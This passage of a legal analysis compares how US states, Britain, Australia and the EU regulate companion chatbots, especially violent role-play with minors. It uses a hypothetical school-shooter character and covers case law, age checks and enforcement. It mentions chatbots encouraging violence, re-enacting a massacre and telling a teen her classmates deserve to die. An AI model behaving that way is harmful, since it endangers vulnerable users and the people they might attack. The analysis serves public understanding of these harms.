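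Oregon's definition is narrower than the others. It covers software designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics and keeping up a personal dialogue. A role-play character that never asks such questions might not be covered. But Oregon's duties towards minors begin when the company "has reason to believe" that a user is under 18, while SB 243 requires actual knowledge. A company whose software has estimated that a user is 15 would find it hard to deny having such a reason. Users in Oregon and Washington can sue, and Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) gives Oregon's damages as $1,000 per violation.

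State legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Congress has produced much less. The best-known federal bill is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. The original version would ban AI companions for minors, require companies to verify every user's age, and allow fines of up to $100,000 for chatbots that encourage suicide or imminent violence. The bill doesn't seem to have become law, and a year after its introduction Levy described Congress as "doing little to regulate AI".

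The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry of September 2025 imposed no safety rules either. The commission used its power to demand information for a study, and ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, to explain, among other things, how they develop and approve characters, test for harm to children and enforce age limits. The question about approval is relevant to the re-enactment of the Belgrade massacre on Character.AI. The commission doesn't seem to have published any findings. It could still bring a case against a company that deceives users about safety, as it can against any business.

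### Britain, Australia and the European Union

Britain's Online Safety Act covers services where users can encounter what other users post. In November 2024, after the Telegraph found characters modelled on Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, Ofcom published an open letter explaining how the Act applies to chatbots. If users can create a chatbot and share it with others, the service is covered, and the law treats the chatbot's output like a human user's post. As a result, Britain has mostly avoided the American argument about who writes a character's reply.

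Under the act, platforms that children are likely to use must also protect them from content that encourages serious violence or gives instructions for it, and from realistic depictions of serious violence against a person or a "fictional creature". This duty is weaker than the one for pornography or the promotion of suicide, which platforms must keep from all children. For violence, platforms must protect only the age groups they judge to be at risk, so they may treat a 15-year-old differently from a 10-year-old.

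A companion chatbot that one person talks to in private, like Replika, can fall outside the act because no other user is involved. In February 2026 the British government said it would use a crime bill then before Parliament to close this gap, by making all chatbot providers meet the act's duties on illegal content. That would help with threats and terrorist material, but usually not with violent stories, because most of them are legal.

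Australia's rules come from industry codes that the eSafety Commissioner registered in September 2025, with those for companion chatbots taking effect in March 2026. Services must assess whether a chatbot could give children pornography, "high-impact" violence or material that promotes self-harm, and riskier services must check ages or prevent such output. The term "high-impact" comes from Australia's system for classifying films and games, where it separates adult material from what teenagers may see. It could cover a graphic massacre scene, but it does not cover affectionate role-play with a killer character.

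The European Union has no law written for companion chatbots. Its AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. It also bans systems that exploit a person's age to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm to that person or somebody else. A chatbot that flattered an angry teenager into attacking someone might break this ban, but nobody seems to have tested this in court.

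The EU's Digital Services Act applies to online platforms that store and publish users' material. Platforms open to minors must ensure a high level of safety for them, and a platform that children can easily enter isn't exempt just because its terms exclude under-18s. A chatbot service with a public catalogue of characters probably counts as a platform under the Act. It is less certain that the duty extends to each line the model writes in a private chat.

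| Law | Who enforces it | Highest penalty | Violence towards others |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Injured users | Actual damages, or $1,000 per violation if greater | Not covered |
| California, Adam's Law | Public prosecutors and harmed children | $15,000 per affected child, plus damages | Encouragement |
| New York, 2025 law | Attorney general | $15,000 a day | Not covered |
| New York, 2027 law | Attorney general | $25,000 per violation, plus damages | Not named, but human characters banned |
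| UK, Online Safety Act | Ofcom | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue | Encouragement, instructions and realistic depictions |
| Australia, industry codes | eSafety Commissioner | A$49.5 million | High-impact depictions |
| EU, AI Act | National authorities | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | Only through harmful manipulation |
| EU, Digital Services Act | National authorities, and the Commission for the largest platforms | 6% of worldwide turnover | Not named |

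### A 15-year-old and a school shooter

Suppose a 15-year-old girl registers with a false birth date and opens the page for a character modelled on a Columbine gunman but written as a devoted boyfriend. The page doesn't mention the massacre.

California's SB 243 does not currently regulate the character. Its duties towards minors don't apply either, because the platform doesn't know the user's age. In Oregon, starting in January, the types of character she chooses might give the platform a reason to believe she is a minor, and the platform would then remind her to take a break.

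Under New York's new law, a company may accept a user's word that she is under 18 but not that she is an adult. The girl's false birth date therefore wouldn't be enough, and the company would have to check her age by some reasonable method. If the check worked, she couldn't talk to the character. Adam's Law would also block the romance, but only on a platform that admits children. A platform that excludes them must determine users' ages and publish a description of how it does so, but the rules on content don't apply to it, even when a girl gets past the check.

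The rules in Britain, Australia and the EU do not clearly forbid a gentle version of the gunman character that neither encourages nor depicts violence. A British platform might have to act if it judged that such characters put a significant number of children at risk, but there is little evidence that they do.

When the character then starts to re-enact the massacre, the answer changes in Britain and, if the scene is graphic enough, probably in Australia. Adam's Law still wouldn't prohibit the scene itself, because acting out a murder in a story isn't the same as encouraging one.

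If the character then tells her that her classmates deserve to die, the platform is much closer to breaking the rules in California, Britain and perhaps the EU. If she then attacks one of them, Adam's Law might let the wounded classmate sue, because it gives that right to a child who "suffers an actual harm" from a violation and does not specify that the child must be the user. A wounded teacher, as an adult, would have to rely on other laws.

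Finally, suppose she tells the character that she is going to do it next month. None of the American laws described above requires the platform to tell the police, and the British act has no general duty to report threats of violence. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires a company that hosts users' material to promptly inform the authorities if it learns of information suggesting that a crime threatening someone's life is likely, even if the crime isn't imminent. But the duty begins only when the company becomes aware of the information, which unfortunately gives companies a reason not to look for it. It could be argued that an automatic flag nobody has read isn't awareness.

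These laws also do little for the families of the gunman's victims. They protect the chatbot's user, and an innocuous character page with a dead child's name and photograph is neither violent nor sexual. JanitorAI's own ban on characters based on real killers and victims is stricter on this point than any law in the table.

### Violent fiction and the US Supreme Court

American legislators have a good reason to write laws that cover self-harm and sex but not violence. In *Brown* (2011), the Supreme Court voted seven to two to strike down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors.

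California had argued that violence could be treated like sexual material, which states may keep from children even when adults have a right to it. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five justices, replied that the United States had no tradition of restricting children's access to violent stories, such as Hansel and Gretel, in which the children kill their captor by baking her in an oven. He wrote that games were protected speech even though players decide what happens, since readers of choose-your-own-adventure books had been doing the same since 1969.

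The law therefore had to pass the court's strictest test, which requires a compelling public interest and a rule drawn narrowly to serve it. California failed both parts. The studies it cited found small correlations between violent games and aggression but didn't show that the games caused it, and the effects were about as large as those found for cartoons. The law also restricted games while leaving equally violent books and films alone, and it let any parent buy the games for a child.

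A law against violent role-play for minors would face the same objections. The evidence that chatbots cause violence is, if anything, weaker than California's evidence about games. A state could answer that a chatbot responds to one child's real grievance, which no game did in 2011. Justice Samuel Alito's opinion, joined only by Chief Justice John Roberts, left room for this argument. Alito agreed that California's law was invalid, but only because it was too vague, and he warned against assuming that a new technology is just like an older one.

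In June 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks for pornography in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. It applied a more lenient test than it had in *Brown* because children have no right to that material. Under *Brown*, they do have a right to violent fiction, so the Texas ruling gives little support to a state that wants to require age checks for violent scenes.

Adam's Law seems fairly safe from a First Amendment challenge because its rule on violence is about encouraging a real child to cause real harm. But if courts decide that a chatbot's replies are protected speech, a company could invoke the First Amendment's narrow test for incitement. New York's ban on human characters is much more vulnerable, since it covers fiction of every kind and has no exception for literature or history. Parsons (2026), in *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children’s Online Safety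 Bills Into Law*, predicted that groups would go to court if states passed more restrictive AI laws, and New York passed one six weeks later.

### Excluding minors or changing the design

AB 1064 would have let children use a companion chatbot only if it wasn't foreseeably capable of encouraging violence. No open-ended chatbot could meet that standard today, since even the best model in the *CompanionSafe* tests sometimes behaved unsafely. Newsom's worry that the bill would amount to a ban was therefore reasonable, although the bill's supporters could answer that a product that fails this way shouldn't be sold to children.

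The "reasonable measures" standard in Adam's Law allows some failures and leaves courts to decide how many. The standard could become meaningful if courts compare companies. A platform whose characters often encourage violence would have trouble calling its measures reasonable when a competitor's characters almost never do. But if the whole industry is equally bad, the standard will achieve very little.

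Adam's Law also gives platforms an incentive to exclude children, because those that do are exempt from the content rules, the time limits and the risk assessment. For violent role-play, this may be acceptable if the age checks work. If they don't, the law rewards companies for claiming to exclude children who still use their sites.

### Age checks and small companies

New York tries to limit how much privacy users lose in age checks. Companies must offer more than one method. LaCasse explains in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that one of them must work without a government document, though the law's text would also allow a method that keeps the user anonymous to the company. The company must delete the age data immediately after the check, unless another law requires it to keep the data.

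California relies first on the user's phone or computer to provide their age. Under a separate law, the operating system or app store sends the user's age bracket when an app starts, so the chatbot company never sees a face or a passport. This is much less intrusive, but it can fail if a child uses a parent's device or if someone entered the wrong age during setup. If the chatbot company receives no age bracket, it must use an age determination made under another state law. It can also skip age checks if it gives every user the protections meant for children. A character platform is unlikely to do this, because adults would lose access to romantic role-play as well.

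Small companies complain that such rules favour large ones, which can afford lawyers in every state. OpenAI supported Adam's Law, and Parsons explains that companies already paying for safety features want their competitors to bear the same costs. Differences between state laws make complying more work, and Gluck suggests that companies might adopt Washington's hourly reminder everywhere because one timer is simpler than several.

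Legislators have written exemptions into their laws, and California's is badly suited to this problem. Adam's Law requires independent audits from 2029, but companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue don't need one until 2032. The winning bid for Character.AI's platform was a small fraction of that amount, so its revenue is surely far below the limit, and most of its rivals are probably exempt too. Companies like OpenAI and Google will therefore need audits years before the sites where reporters found school shooter characters.

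The fines could still hurt a small company. Adam's Law sets fines of up to $5,000 per affected child for negligent violations, so a violation affecting 1,000 children could cost a company $5 million, half the cash in the opening bid for the platform.

### Enforcement so far

Italy has taken the strongest action against a companion chatbot. In February 2023 its data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, partly because the app had no real age check and gave children unsuitable replies. In 2025 the authority fined Replika's owner €5 million for breaking privacy law. The company had no valid legal basis for using people's data, explained its practices poorly and still didn't check ages properly. The fine was not based on anything Replika said about violence, though Jaswant Singh Chail had discussed his plan with the chatbot little more than a year before the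 first order.

In January 2026, Britain's regulator, Ofcom, began investigating a companion chatbot service over age checks for pornography. Australia's regulator has demanded information from companies, but no fine under the chatbot codes seems to be public.

Nobody seems to have reported a penalty under SB 243 or New York's first law. Both laws are recent, and a company can meet many of their requirements by displaying notices and a crisis line. American states have tended to use their older consumer protection laws instead, as Kentucky did against Character.AI. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI under such laws in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults.
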